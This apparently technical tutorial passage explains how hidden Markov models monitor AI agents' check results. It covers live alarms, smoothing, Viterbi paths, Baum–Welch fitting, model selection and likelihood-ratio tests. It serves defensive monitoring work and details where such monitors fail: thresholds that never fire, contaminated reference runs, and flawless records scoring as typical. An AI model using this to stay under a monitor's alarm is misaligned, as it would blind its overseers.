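The simplest live detector raises an alarm when the belief in U reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the alarm goes off after the fourth check, on the third failure in a row. A longer run of passes before the failures makes little difference. The belief settles at about 0.04 instead of falling to zero, because a breakdown is possible at every step, and three consecutive failures then raise it to 0.93.

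One passed check is enough to switch the alarm off. The predicted belief in U before the fifth check is 0.836, and it falls to 0.694 if the agent passes. A pass is quite likely even if the agent is unreliable, because it still passes 40 percent of its checks in that state. If the agent then fails the sixth check, the belief rises to 0.914 and the alarm returns. To keep the alarm from switching on and off, an operator can leave it on until someone has looked at the run, or clear it only when the belief falls below a second, much lower threshold.

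A very high threshold can make the alarm useless. Each prediction includes a 10 percent chance that an unreliable agent has recovered, which lowers a high belief. With the example's parameters, endless failures raise the belief towards 0.978 but never past it, so an alarm set at 0.98 would never sound.

If the model is correct, an agent assigned a belief of 0.925 in U is reliable 7.5 percent of the time. This is the chance that an alarm at that belief is mistaken, which is different from the false alarm rate, the frequency of alarms when nothing has changed. The 7.5 percent figure also depends on each observation being a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the third check only repeats the second, so its result had to be the same. It should then leave the predicted belief of 0.313 unchanged, and the failure at step 4 would raise the belief to 0.735, well below the alarm threshold. The filter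 gives 0.925 because it counts the repeat as new evidence.

This problem is severe for Song and colleagues, because they compute each observation from all the text the model has written so far, so successive observations overlap heavily. They describe their filter as a misspecified model for monitoring, and test how well it works in practice. On the hardest problems of a standard mathematics benchmark, they measured how often the filter ranked a solution that ended correctly above one that ended wrongly, where guessing scores 0.5. The score was 0.500 after 5 percent of the text, 0.586 after a quarter and 0.786 at the end, so a very early alarm would have been no better than guessing. On a set of olympiad-level problems, alarms based on signs such as self-correction in the text would have saved about half of the computing used on wrong solutions. But 45 to 51 percent of the correct solutions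 would also have set off the alarm. An operator could accept that if an alarm only prompts a quick second check, but not if it stops the run.

An operator may care less about the current state than about whether the task will succeed. If success depends on the observations only through the current state, the conversion is a weighted average of the success rates in the two states:

$$P(\text{success} \mid y_{1:t}) = \rho_R\, q_t(R) + \rho_U\, q_t(U)$$

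Suppose agents that are reliable at this point complete 90 percent of tasks and unreliable ones complete 30 percent. A belief of 0.925 in U then means a 35 percent chance of success. Reading the belief in R directly as the chance of success would give 7.5 percent, far too low.

### Looking back with the whole run

The belief at step 2 was 0.309, but two more failures followed, and someone investigating the run afterwards should use them. This calculation is called smoothing. It needs the probability of everything observed after step $t$, given the state at step $t$:

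$$\beta_t(i) = P(y_{t+1:T} \mid X_t = i)$$

At the last step nothing remains to be observed, so $\beta_T(i) = 1$ for every state. Earlier values come from working backwards. From state $i$, the agent moves to some state $j$, produces the next observation there, and then produces the rest:

$$\beta_t(i) = \sum_j a_{ij}\, b_j(y_{t+1})\, \beta_{t+1}(j)$$

Once the state at step $t$ is known, the earlier and later observations are independent of each other. The smoothed probability is therefore the belief multiplied by the backward value and rescaled:

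$$P(X_t = i \mid y_{1:T}) = \frac{q_t(i)\, \beta_t(i)}{\sum_k q_t(k)\, \beta_t(k)}$$

In the example, the only observation after step 3 is the final failure. Its probability is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.125 if the agent is reliable at step 3 and 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.90 × 0.6 = 0.55 if it is unreliable. Repeating the calculation for the earlier steps gives the rest of the table.

| Step | Result | $\beta_t(R)$ | $\beta_t(U)$ | Belief in U at the time | Smoothed probability of U |
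|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 0.0116 | 0.1613 | 0.023 | 0.245 |
| 2 | fail | 0.0284 | 0.2983 | 0.309 | 0.825 |
| 3 | fail | 0.1250 | 0.5500 | 0.732 | 0.923 |
| 4 | fail | 1 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.925 |

The last two failures are about ten times as probable if the agent was already unreliable at step 2, which raises the probability that it was unreliable then from 0.309 to 0.825. Later observations can also lower a probability. If the run had ended with a pass at step 3, the smoothed probability for step 2 would be 0.187.

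The smoothed probabilities point to step 2, where the agent made its first edit, as the place to start reading the log, rather than step 4, where the alarm went off. There is also a one-in-four chance that the trouble had begun by step 1, when the agent read the program and passed its check, so it is worth checking whether the agent misread something.

The backward values also shrink over a long run, so a program usually rescales them with the same constants $c_t$. A useful way to test the code is to check that $\sum_i \alpha_t(i)\beta_t(i)$ equals the likelihood at every step, which here is 0.0132 at all four steps. Ephraim and Merhav credit Lindgren, and Askar and Derin, with recursions for filtering and smoothing that are numerically stable without added scaling.

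Smoothed probabilities cannot trigger a live alarm because they depend on later observations. For the same reason, they are also unsuitable for measuring how quickly an alarm would have gone off. In the example, the smoothed probability passes 0.9 at step 3, one step before any live detector using this belief could have reached that level. An operator can partly solve this by waiting a little before judging each step, accepting some delay in exchange for a better estimate. The probability that the agent was unreliable at step 2 rises from 0.309 at the time to 0.663 after one more check and 0.825 after two.

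### The most probable path

Smoothing gives a separate probability for each step. For a written account of the run, an investigator may prefer a single story, such as "the agent was reliable at step 1 and unreliable from step 2 onwards". The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable complete path. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, it is the forward algorithm with the sum replaced by a maximum:

$$v_t(j) = b_j(y_t)\, \max_i\, v_{t-1}(i)\, a_{ij}, \qquad v_1(j) = \pi_j\, b_j(y_1)$$

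Here $v_t(j)$ is the joint probability of the observations so far and the most likely single path that ends in state $j$ at step $t$. At each step the program also stores a backpointer, which records the previous state that gave the maximum. At the end it picks the state with the largest value and follows the backpointers to the start.

In the example, the backpointers lead from U at step 4 to U at steps 3 and 2, and then to R at step 1. On this path, the agent breaks down after the first step. The path has a probability of 0.0075, which is 57 percent of the likelihood. The path on which the agent was unreliable from the start accounts for another 24 percent.

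Here the best path agrees with the most probable state at each step, but the two can differ. If the four results were pass, fail, pass, fail, the smoothed probabilities of U would be 0.133, 0.443, 0.471 and 0.589, so the most probable states, taken one at a time, would be R, R, R, U. The Viterbi path would be R, R, R, R. It is the most probable single path, with 38 percent of the likelihood, but several paths end in U, with the breakdown at different times, and together they have 59 percent. The path R, R, R, U has only 12 percent. In a model where some transitions have zero probability, choosing each state separately can even produce an impossible path.

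The better choice depends on which errors matter. Taking the most probable state at each step minimizes the expected number of mislabelled steps. Ephraim and Merhav describe an early use by Raviv, who worked on recognizing printed characters at IBM in 1967 and wanted as few wrong characters as possible. The Viterbi algorithm maximizes the probability that the whole path is right. IBM's speech researchers used it in the 1970s to decode spoken language. Its advantage for an investigator is that it gives a consistent sequence of events.

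The best path can change with each new check. After two checks of the original run, it is R, R, and after three it is R, U, U. A program can compute the path live, as Song and colleagues note, but the states it assigns to earlier steps may change until the run ends. The path also doesn't show how uncertain those states are. In a run of several hundred checks, even the best path usually has a tiny probability, because moving a breakdown by one step often gives a path that is nearly as probable. A report that dates the breakdown to step 212 should therefore include the smoothed probabilities for the surrounding steps.

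## Estimating the model from past runs with the Baum–Welch algorithm

The running example uses invented numbers. With a real agent, the modeler has only a set of past runs and must estimate the initial, transition and emission probabilities from them. If the log showed the hidden state at every step, the modeler could estimate these probabilities by counting, as with an ordinary Markov chain. The Baum–Welch algorithm uses expected counts instead. It starts with a guess at the parameters and computes from it how probable each state was at each step. A step with a 0.8 probability of U then counts as 0.8 of a step in U and 0.2 of a step in R.

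### Re-estimation as counting

Let $\gamma_t(i)$ be the smoothed probability of state $i$ at step $t$. Counting transitions also requires the probability of each pair of successive states, which combines the forward values with the backward ones:

$$\xi_t(i,j) = P(X_t = i, X_{t+1} = j \mid y_{1:T}) = \frac{\alpha_t(i)\, a_{ij}\, b_j(y_{t+1})\, \beta_{t+1}(j)}{P(y_{1:T})}$$

The new estimates are ratios of expected counts:

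$$\hat\pi_i = \gamma_1(i), \qquad \hat a_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \xi_t(i,j)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma_t(i)}, \qquad \hat b_j(k) = \frac{\sum_{t:\, y_t = k} \gamma_t(j)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma_t(j)}$$

The algorithm then repeats the calculation with the new estimates until the likelihood stops rising noticeably. With several runs, the algorithm sums the numerators and the denominators separately over all runs before dividing, and averages the initial probabilities. It should not join the runs end to end, because that would count a transition from the last step of one run to the first step of the next.

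In the running example, the smoothed probabilities of U are 0.245, 0.825, 0.923 and 0.925, so the agent spent an expected 2.918 of its four steps in U. The last three steps, which were the failures, contribute 2.673 of that. The new failure probability in U is therefore 2.673/2.918, or 0.916.

| Parameter | Starting value | Expected count | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| U at step 1 | 0.05 | 0.245 of 1 | 0.245 |
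| Move from R to U | 0.05 | 0.701 of 1.007 | 0.696 |
| Move from U to R | 0.10 | 0.021 of 1.993 | 0.010 |
| Failure in R | 0.1 | 0.327 of 1.082 | 0.302 |
| Failure in U | 0.6 | 2.673 of 2.918 | 0.916 |

The first iteration raises the likelihood of the run from 0.0132 to 0.325. The likelihood reaches 0.73 after the second iteration and 0.97 after the third, and it approaches 1 with further iterations. In the limit, the agent starts in R, passes one check, then moves to U and fails every later check. This model gives the observed run a probability of 1 and every other run of four checks a probability of 0.

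After one iteration, the probability of a run of four passes falls from 0.561 under the starting values to 0.007 under the new estimates. An operator who used the new model as a reference would mistake a faultless run for a very strange one. The estimates for R rest on about one step's worth of evidence, and the five free parameters are more than enough to reproduce four checks exactly.

We can estimate roughly how much data is enough by assuming that the states are visible. In a log of 100 checks from the running example, about 67 are in R, and only three or four of those lead to a breakdown. The standard error of the estimated breakdown probability would then be about 0.027, more than half the true value of 0.05. With 1,000 checks it would be about 0.008. The errors are larger when the states are hidden, because the modeler also has to infer which steps were in R.

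### Why an iteration cannot lower the likelihood

The likelihood sums over all hidden paths, which makes it awkward to maximize directly. As Ephraim and Merhav set out, the 1970 paper by Baum, Petrie, Soules and Weiss works with an easier auxiliary function. Let $\theta$ be the current parameters and $\theta'$ any others. The auxiliary function is the average log-probability that $\theta'$ gives to a path together with the observations, where the average weights each path by its probability under $\theta$:

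$$Q(\theta, \theta') = \sum_{x} P(x \mid y, \theta)\, \log P(x, y \mid \theta')$$

The change in the log-likelihood is never smaller than the change in this function:

$$\log \frac{P(y \mid \theta')}{P(y \mid \theta)} = \log \sum_x P(x \mid y, \theta)\, \frac{P(x, y \mid \theta')}{P(x, y \mid \theta)} \;\ge\; Q(\theta, \theta') - Q(\theta, \theta)$$

The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Any $\theta'$ that raises $Q$ therefore raises the log-likelihood by at least as much.

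$Q$ is easy to maximize because the probability of a path is a product, so its logarithm is a sum. Each parameter's logarithm appears in $Q$ multiplied by its expected count. For a row of probabilities $p_k$ with expected counts $n_k$, the sum $\sum_k n_k \log p_k$ is largest when each $p_k$ is $n_k$ divided by the row's total expected count, which gives the re-estimation formulas.

Baum and Eagon had reached the same conclusion by algebra three years earlier. In the running example, each path contributes a product of eight parameters (one initial, three transition and four emission probabilities), so every term of the likelihood polynomial $P$ has degree eight. Let $x_{ij}$ be entry $j$ in row $i$ of the parameters, where each row sums to 1. Their theorem concerns the transformation

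$$x_{ij} \;\to\; \frac{x_{ij}\, \partial P/\partial x_{ij}}{\sum_k x_{ik}\, \partial P/\partial x_{ik}}$$

and shows that it increases $P$ unless it leaves every parameter unchanged. The quantity $x_{ij}\,\partial P/\partial x_{ij}$, divided by $P$, is the expected number of times that the hidden path uses the parameter. For the move from R to U it is 0.701, as in the table. The proof needs only Hölder's inequality and the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. It depends on $P$ being a polynomial, which is the case for a finite alphabet. The argument with $Q$ also covers continuous observations such as a grader's score.

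Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) presented the general method, the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, for any problem with incomplete data, including censored measurements, missing values and factor analysis. The expectation step computes $Q$, and the maximization step maximizes it. In an HMM, the missing data are the hidden states. Bilmes's *A Gentle Tutorial of the EM Algorithm* (1998) derives the Baum–Welch formulas in this way.

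If the modeler gives each state a normal distribution over scores, the new mean for a state is the average score weighted by $\gamma_t$, and the new variance is the average squared distance from that mean, with the same weights. If a state is fitted to a single score that occurs many times, such as exactly 0, its variance can shrink towards zero and the likelihood can grow without limit. A lower bound on the variance prevents this.

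### What a large amount of data guarantees

A rising likelihood does not show that the final estimates are close to the truth. Baum and Petrie's results on convergence and normally distributed errors apply to the parameters that globally maximize the likelihood. They require finitely many states and symbols, a single fixed HMM that generates the data, a chain that has settled into its long-run behavior, and probabilities that are all positive. Petrie weakened the last requirement in 1969.

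Leroux extended the convergence result in 1992 to observations of almost any kind, including continuous scores. According to Bickel and Ritov (1996), in *Inference in hidden Markov models I*, his approach seemed unable to give the distribution of the errors. Bickel and Ritov returned to Baum and Petrie's techniques, whose central insight is that observations from the distant past add very little to what recent ones reveal about the present. They showed that, for parameters within a distance of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the truth, where $n$ is the number of steps, the log-likelihood is close to a quadratic function. This let them construct estimates that are practically equivalent to maximum likelihood and have normally distributed errors of known size. They left open whether the maximum-likelihood estimate itself has this property. Bickel, Ritov and Rydén proved in 1998 that it does:

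$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta - \theta_0) \to N(0, J^{-1})$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the true parameter and $J$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the average log-likelihood curves at its peak. Four times as much data halves the errors. The result requires the true parameter to lie strictly inside the allowed range, so it doesn't cover a transition whose true probability is zero. Baum–Welch does not produce $J$, so the modeler has to compute it separately to attach error bars.

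These theorems apply to a single run whose length grows without limit, but an operator usually has many short runs. Under the standard theory for independent samples, enough independent short runs also give good estimates. They also make it possible to estimate the initial probabilities, which one long run cannot do because it has only one starting point.

A harder problem is that no HMM generates an agent's log. Ephraim and Merhav describe Finesso's result that, in this case and with a finite alphabet, the estimates approach the parameters of the HMM closest to the real process, measured by the average log-likelihood lost per step. Even the closest HMM may be a poor model. For example, if an agent often retries a failed step and fails again for the same reason, the fitted model can account for the repeats only by overestimating how long unreliable spells last. Hoff (2016), in *A Review and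 Application of Hidden Markov Models*, covers an extension called the double chain Markov model, in which the emission probabilities also depend on the previous observation. For pass-or-fail checks, each state then has one failure probability after a pass and another after a failure. Baum–Welch can fit this model with only a small change, keeping separate expected counts for the two cases.

### Local maxima and starting points

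All these guarantees concern the global maximum of the likelihood. Baum–Welch may instead stop at a local maximum, where every small change in the parameters lowers the likelihood but some distant parameters would do better. Baum and Eagon claimed only that the iterations approach the set of local maxima from almost all starting points. Baum and Sell showed that an isolated local maximum has a surrounding region that the algorithm cannot leave once it has entered, so more iterations won't make up for a bad starting point. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for the Baum-Welch Algorithm* (Yang, Balakrishnan and Wainwright, 2015) describes the corresponding region around a global maximum. The algorithm is guaranteed to end near that maximum if it starts close enough, but the modeler doesn't know in advance where the maximum is.

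Some bad starting values are easy to recognize. If both states start with the same failure probability and every other probability is 0.5, each step counts equally towards both states, so they stay identical in every iteration. A transition probability that starts at zero also stays there, because its expected count is zero. If the modeler in the running example starts by ruling out all moves between R and U, the algorithm can reach a likelihood of at most 0.75³ × 0.25 = 0.105 for the four checks, although other parameters give 1. Zeros are useful for forbidding a transition, such as recovery without a restart, but they shouldn't be there by accident.

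The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from perhaps twenty or fifty starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. One start should come from what the operator already believes about the agent, and the rest should be random. It is mildly reassuring if several starts arrive at the same parameters. If two very different models have nearly the same likelihood, the modeler should look at both, because one may separate reliable from unreliable work while the other separates editing from testing, and the likelihood does not indicate which the operator needs.

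If the observations come from a finite alphabet, compressing them gives another way to check whether Baum–Welch has stopped near the global maximum. Ephraim and Merhav describe an inequality, due to Ziv, that uses the sequence's Lempel–Ziv compressed length to set an upper bound on the likelihood under any parameters. If the fitted model's likelihood is close to this bound, it must also be close to the global maximum. The error in the bound goes to zero slowly as the sequence grows, so the check is useful for long logs but not for short runs.

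A shortcut is to find the Viterbi path, treat its states as known and estimate the probabilities by counting. Jelinek and his colleagues at IBM used a version of this in 1976. On the running example, the path R, U, U, U gives failure probabilities of 0 in R and 1 in U, so the shortcut reaches the useless model after one iteration. Ephraim and Merhav note that when each observation is a single number, the estimates do not converge to the true values even with unlimited data. The method works much better when each observation is a long list of measurements that leaves little doubt about the state, as in speech recognition.

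### Priors and sampling for small samples

When runs are few, the modeler can add information from elsewhere. A prior distribution expresses what the parameters probably are before anyone looks at the new data, and in its most convenient form it acts like counts from imaginary earlier runs. Gupta and Chen (2011), in *Theory and Use of the EM Algorithm*, call the resulting method MAP EM, for "maximum a posteriori". Suppose the prior is worth 100 steps in R, with 10 failures and 5 breakdowns, and 50 steps in U, with 30 failures. One iteration on the four checks then gives these estimates:

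$$\hat b_U(\text{fail}) = \frac{30 + 2.673}{50 + 2.918} = 0.617, \qquad \hat b_R(\text{fail}) = \frac{10 + 0.327}{100 + 1.082} = 0.102$$

The breakdown probability moves from 0.05 to 0.056. These estimates are sensible, but nearly all their information comes from the prior. If the 150 imaginary steps reflect a different agent or easier tasks, the detector will too, until the real data outweigh them.

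MAP EM still returns a single set of parameters. Gibbs sampling, which Robert, Celeux and Diebolt developed for HMMs, shows how uncertain those parameters are. The sampler first draws a hidden path according to its probability under the current parameters. It then counts the transitions and emissions on that path, adds the prior counts, and draws new parameters from the distribution that the totals define. After many repetitions, the draws describe the range of parameters that the data and the prior support. If the draws for the failure probability in U run from 0.3 to 0.9, the operator can compute the belief in U for each draw and see whether an alarm depends on which value is right.

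### Interchangeable labels and parameters that the data cannot reveal

Because the state labels are interchangeable, a model with $K$ states has $K!$ equivalent versions. This is harmless for a single Baum–Welch fit if someone checks the fitted table before naming the states, but it causes trouble when an operator refits the model every month. If the state with many failures is labeled 2 in May but 1 in June, a monitor that still watches state 2 will raise alarms about healthy agents.

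The state labels can also switch while a Gibbs sampler is running. If the sampler spends half its time in each labeling of the running example, the average failure probability is (0.1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.35 for both states, which is wrong for each. Sorting the states by failure probability in every draw fixes this when the two probabilities are far apart. When they are close, sorting may assign some draws to the wrong state, and with four states and many symbols there may be no obvious quantity to sort by.

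Petrie's result that two models are indistinguishable only if they differ by relabelling has exceptions. Suppose the hidden state has no memory, so that the agent is in U with probability 1/3 at each step. If checks fail with probability 0.6 in U and 0.1 in the other state, they are independent and fail at an overall rate of 0.267. A memoryless model with two equally likely states and failure probabilities of 0.2 and 0.333 produces the same distribution of data, as does a one-state model with a failure probability of 0.267, so no number of runs can distinguish the three.

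For pass-or-fail checks, all the information about the hidden states comes from how the results cluster. In a long log, the frequencies of single checks and neighbouring pairs give two independent numbers, but the two-state model has four parameters apart from the initial probabilities. Triples of successive checks give four numbers, which is just enough. If unreliable spells last only a step or two, there is little clustering and the likelihood is nearly flat in some directions. Running Baum–Welch from different starting points will then give very different parameters with almost the same likelihood. Richer observations help. Leroux showed that the parameters are identifiable when the mixture of outputs at a single step determines its components, as it does for Poisson event counts if each state has a different average.

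### Choosing the number of states

Adding a state never lowers the maximum likelihood, because the larger model can always reproduce the smaller one. Researchers usually decide whether an improvement is real with a likelihood-ratio test, which compares twice the gain in log-likelihood with a chi-square distribution. A thesis chapter, *Testing in hidden Markov models under nonstandard conditions*, explains that the test works for HMMs when the number of states is fixed and the true parameters lie inside their allowed range.

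The test fails when the question is whether there is one state or two. If one state is correct, many two-state models are equally correct. Both states may have the same failure probability, so the transition probabilities can be anything, or the agent may never enter U, so U can have any failure probability. The chi-square result assumes that the estimates gather around one true point, but here there are many true points, some of them on the boundary of the allowed range. A modeler can instead simulate many data sets from the fitted one-state model, fit both models to each, and see how often the gain is at least as large as in the real data.

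Testing a parameter value on the boundary of its range causes a milder problem, even when the number of states is fixed. For example, the hypothesis that an unreliable spell never lasts longer than one step is $a_{UU} = 0$, the lowest value a probability can take. In large samples, the test statistic under this hypothesis is exactly zero half the time and follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom the other half, so the 5 percent threshold is 2.71 instead of 3.84. In the thesis chapter's simulations, when the states produced clearly different observations, the statistic was zero far more than half the time unless the sample was huge.

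The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) avoids a test by charging for each parameter:

$$\text{BIC} = -2 \log P(y \mid \hat\theta) + p \log n$$

Here $p$ is the number of free parameters, $n$ is the number of observations, and the model with the lowest BIC is preferred. For pass-or-fail checks, a model with $K$ states has $K^2 + K - 1$ free parameters, which is 5 for two states and 11 for three. With 1,000 checks, adding a third state must raise the log-likelihood by at least 20.7 to lower the BIC. If those checks come from 100 separate runs and the modeler uses the number of runs as $n$, the threshold drops to 13.8. It isn't obvious which choice of $n$ is right. Like the chi-square test, the standard derivation of BIC assumes that the true parameters form a single well-defined point, so the penalty is only a rule of thumb when a model has too many states.

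Alternatively, the modeler can fit each model to earlier runs and compute its predictive log score on later ones. The score is the sum of $\log c_t$ over all checks in the later runs, where $c_t$ is the probability the model assigned to each result before it was observed. In the example, the model that fitted four checks perfectly would score minus infinity on the first later run with a different pattern. The modeler should hold out whole runs, since neighbouring steps of one run are too similar for a fair test. The models should then be compared run by run to see whether the difference between them is larger than the ordinary variation.

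For a monitor, the predictive score is usually a better guide than BIC. BIC is designed to find the correct number of states, but an agent's log has no such number. For instance, if unreliable spells tend to last about ten steps, a single state can't reproduce that, because its most common spell length is always one step. With enough data, BIC will select several states that together approximate the right lengths. The predictive score will also improve if those states forecast better, and it shows by how much. If a fourth state barely improves the forecasts and nobody can say what it means, three states are easier to supervise.

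### Which runs to learn from

The reference model is fitted only to normal runs, so its states are phases of acceptable work, such as easy and difficult stretches. A detector built on it can therefore show that a new run is unusual, but not that the agent is unreliable.

The claim also depends on who accepted the runs and how. Suppose that 5 of 100 accepted runs, each with ten checks, came from an agent that was unreliable throughout. Including them raises the failure probability in a one-state model only slightly, from 0.1 to about 0.125. A two-state model can fit a separate state to the bad runs, which makes a later run with six failures in ten checks about 27 times as probable as under the one-state model. Extra states can therefore make a reference model less likely to flag the kinds of bad runs that reviewers accepted by mistake.

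Baum–Welch can find a state like U in a mixed set of unlabeled runs, and the detector can then report the belief that the agent is in a state where it fails often. The mixture must resemble normal use. If the modeler adds extra failed runs to give the algorithm more to learn from, the estimated probabilities of starting in U and of moving to U may both rise from 0.05 to 0.20. The belief in U after one pass and one failure would then be 0.69 instead of 0.31. The modeler can use the set with extra failures to estimate the emission probabilities, but should take the initial and transition probabilities from an ordinary sample of runs.

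When every step is labelled, the model can be estimated by counting instead of with Baum–Welch, which avoids local maxima and interchangeable states. The detector's output can then be read as the estimated probability of what the labellers called unreliable. Full labels support the strongest claim about a known problem, but no claim about kinds of failure missing from the labelled runs. The model also reproduces the labellers' errors. For example, people who know that a run ended badly may mark its early steps as unreliable when nothing in the log justified that at the time, and the fitted model will then place breakdowns too early.

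If people have labelled only whole runs as good or bad, the modeler can fit one HMM to each group and compare a new run's likelihood under the two models. This comparison can indicate that the run resembles past bad runs more than past good ones, but not when the trouble began. If people have labelled only some of the steps, Baum–Welch can use those labels directly. At a step labelled U, the program sets the emission probability of every other state to zero for that step alone, and the forward and backward calculations carry the information to the unlabelled steps around it. Even a few dozen labelled steps can be enough to identify the bad state among the fitted ones, and they make the algorithm less likely to divide the runs by task difficulty instead.

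## Judging whether a finished run is too improbable

A run's likelihood shrinks with every check. In the running example's two-state model, the sequence pass, fail, fail, fail has a likelihood of 0.0132, while a typical run of a hundred checks has a likelihood of about $10^{-23}$.

A run's likelihood also depends on the observation alphabet. If the log also records which of four equally common tools the agent called at each step, the likelihood of a four-step run falls by a factor of 4⁴ = 256, although the agent behaved no differently. With continuous observations, the units matter too, and rescaling a grade from 0–1 to 0–100 lowers the log-likelihood by 4.6 per step. A likelihood is therefore informative only when compared with the likelihoods of other runs under the same model or with the likelihood of the same run under another model.

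### A score per step

Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of steps removes most of the effect of length:

$$s = \frac{1}{T} \log P(y_{1:T}) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log c_t$$

Here $c_t$ is again the probability that the model gave to the observation at step $t$, given the earlier observations. As a run generated by the model gets longer, this score converges to a constant. With a finite alphabet, the constant is minus the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next observation given all the earlier ones. Ephraim and Merhav trace the finite-alphabet result to a general theorem of Shannon, McMillan and Breiman, and they credit Leroux with the version for continuous observations.

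A one-state reference model fitted to runs of an agent that was reliable throughout might have each check fail independently with probability 0.1. Its entropy rate is −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.325, so long normal runs score about −0.325 per step. An HMM's entropy rate has no such formula, but a modeler can simulate a very long run and take its average score. The two-state model's entropy rate is about 0.53.

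The theorem describes runs of unlimited length, and the score of a short run can be far from the limit. Under the one-state model, the standard deviation of the score is 0.21 for runs of ten checks and 0.066 for runs of a hundred. A normal agent fails at least three checks out of ten in 7 percent of runs, but at least thirty out of a hundred in fewer than one run in ten million. If exactly 30 percent of the checks fail, the score is the same at both lengths, so a single threshold would be too strict for short runs or too lax for long ones.

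The simplest way to set the threshold is to score held-out normal runs of similar length, because the runs used to fit the model would score too well. With 199 held-out runs, the operator can flag any new run that scores below the second-lowest. If the new run is also normal and comes from the same mix of tasks, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so the false alarm rate is 2/200, or 1 percent per run. Ties can only lower this rate. The argument holds even if the reference model describes the agent poorly, although a poor model will usually miss more of the bad runs.

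Comparing a run only with others of similar length will hide unusual length, which may be a sign that the agent is going round in circles. The operator should therefore monitor run length separately.

### Why the test needs two sides

A run can be abnormal because its score is too high as well as too low. Under the one-state model, sixty passes in a row have a probability of 0.9⁶⁰ = 0.0018, so fewer than one normal run in five hundred would look like this. But because a pass is the most likely result at every step, this is also the most probable sequence of sixty checks. It therefore gets the highest possible score, −0.105, and a test that flags only low scores would miss it.

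A normal run of sixty checks has about six failures. Any particular sequence with six failures has a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁹, but there are about 50 million such sequences, and together they have a probability of 0.17. The all-pass sequence is more probable than any one of them, but there is only one such sequence, so a run with no failures is less probable than a run with six.

Data from a different source can easily score higher under the reference model than data the model itself generates. An agent that never fails a check scores −0.105, while the model's own data score −0.325. A theorem that Ephraim and Merhav describe does not rule this out. It states that if one HMM generates the data, no other HMM can achieve a higher score per step in the long run, and another can equal it only if the two give the same probability to every possible run. The theorem compares models on the same data,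 so it does not cover a monitor that uses one model to score data from different sources.

The same problem occurs with much larger models. Neural networks trained to model a data set sometimes assign unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than their own training data. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes that familiar data lie in the model's typical set, the outcomes it would ordinarily generate, and that this set need not include the regions of highest density. The paper's test compares the likelihood of new data with the distribution of likelihoods that the model usually assigns. It detected the unfamiliar data in several cases where earlier work had found high likelihoods.

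The operator can set an upper threshold for the agent's score in the same way as the lower one. With 199 held-out runs, flagging scores above the second-highest as well as below the second-lowest gives a total false alarm rate of 2 percent. A perfect record has to be fairly long to be suspicious, since thirty passes in a row occur in 4 percent of normal runs and it takes 44 to bring the probability below 1 percent. An alarm on the high side also calls for a different response, which is to test whether the check still works before examining the agent.

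Even a two-sided test can miss some divergences, because under the one-state model the score depends only on how many checks failed. An agent that passes 54 checks and then fails six in a row gets the same score as one whose six failures are scattered across the run.

### When the reference model already contains the fault

The run pass, fail, fail, fail has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0009 under the one-state model and 0.0132 under the two-state model. The probability is higher under the two-state model because it includes a breakdown state, in which most checks fail, that can account for the three failures.

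The total probability of all four-check runs at least as improbable as this one depends on the model. Under the one-state model, these are the runs with three or four failures, and their total probability is 0.0037. Under the two-state model, they are eight of the sixteen possible runs, and their total probability is 0.072. An alarm set to flag the least probable 1 percent of runs would therefore flag this run under the first model but not under the second.

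This is why bad runs that reviewers accept by mistake can do so much harm to a reference model with several states. Adding more data of the same kind increases the harm, because the model then describes the bad runs more accurately.

An operator still needs the two-state model to compute the belief in U, which is 0.925 after the fourth check. To detect unknown problems as well as known ones, the operator also needs a separate reference model fitted only to accepted runs.

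### Comparing two models

If the operator can describe the feared failure as a model of its own, there is no need to ask whether a run is improbable in general. The question becomes which of the two models explains it better. Let $P_0$ be the probability under the reference model and $P_1$ the probability under the alternative. The log-likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda = \log \frac{P_1(y_{1:T})}{P_0(y_{1:T})} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{c_t^{(1)}}{c_t^{(0)}}$$

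where $c_t^{(1)}$ and $c_t^{(0)}$ are the probabilities that the two models gave to the observation at step $t$. Length and alphabet no longer distort the comparison, because both models have to predict the same observations. Recording an irrelevant tool name, for example, multiplies both likelihoods by the same factor.

In the example, the reference model has one state and the alternative is the two-state model, in which the agent can break down.

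| Step | Result | Probability under the one-state model | Probability under the two-state model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 0.900 | 0.875 | −0.03 |
| 2 | fail | 0.100 | 0.135 | 0.30 |
| 3 | fail | 0.100 | 0.256 | 0.94 |
| 4 | fail | 0.100 | 0.436 | 1.47 |

The total is 2.68, so the run is 14.6 times as probable under the two-state model. Each failure adds more to the total than the one before, because the two-state model gives another failure a higher probability after each one.

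Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test does better at distinguishing two fully specified models. Let $A$ be the set of runs for which $P_1 > k P_0$, where $k$ is the alarm threshold. Let $B$ be the set of runs that trigger some rival test whose false alarm rate is no higher, so that $P_0(B) \le P_0(A)$. Runs that are in both sets contribute equally to both tests. Every run that is only in $A$ has $P_1 > kP_0$, and every run that is only in $B$ has $P_1 \le kP_0$. Therefore

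$$P_1(A) - P_1(B) \;\ge\; k\,[P_0(A) - P_0(B)] \;\ge\; 0$$

and the likelihood-ratio test detects at least as many runs from the alternative model as its rival does.

The sixteen possible runs of four checks illustrate the lemma. A test that alarms on three or more failures has a false alarm rate of 0.37 percent. If the operator can tolerate a rate of 1.2 percent, the test can also alarm on one of the six sequences with two failures. All six have the same probability under the reference model (0.0081). Under the alternative, pass, pass, fail, fail has a probability of 0.028, while fail, fail, pass, pass has a probability of only 0.012, because it would usually require both an early breakdown and a recovery. The ratio test therefore adds pass, pass, fail, fail, whereas a test based on the number of failures could not distinguish the two sequences.

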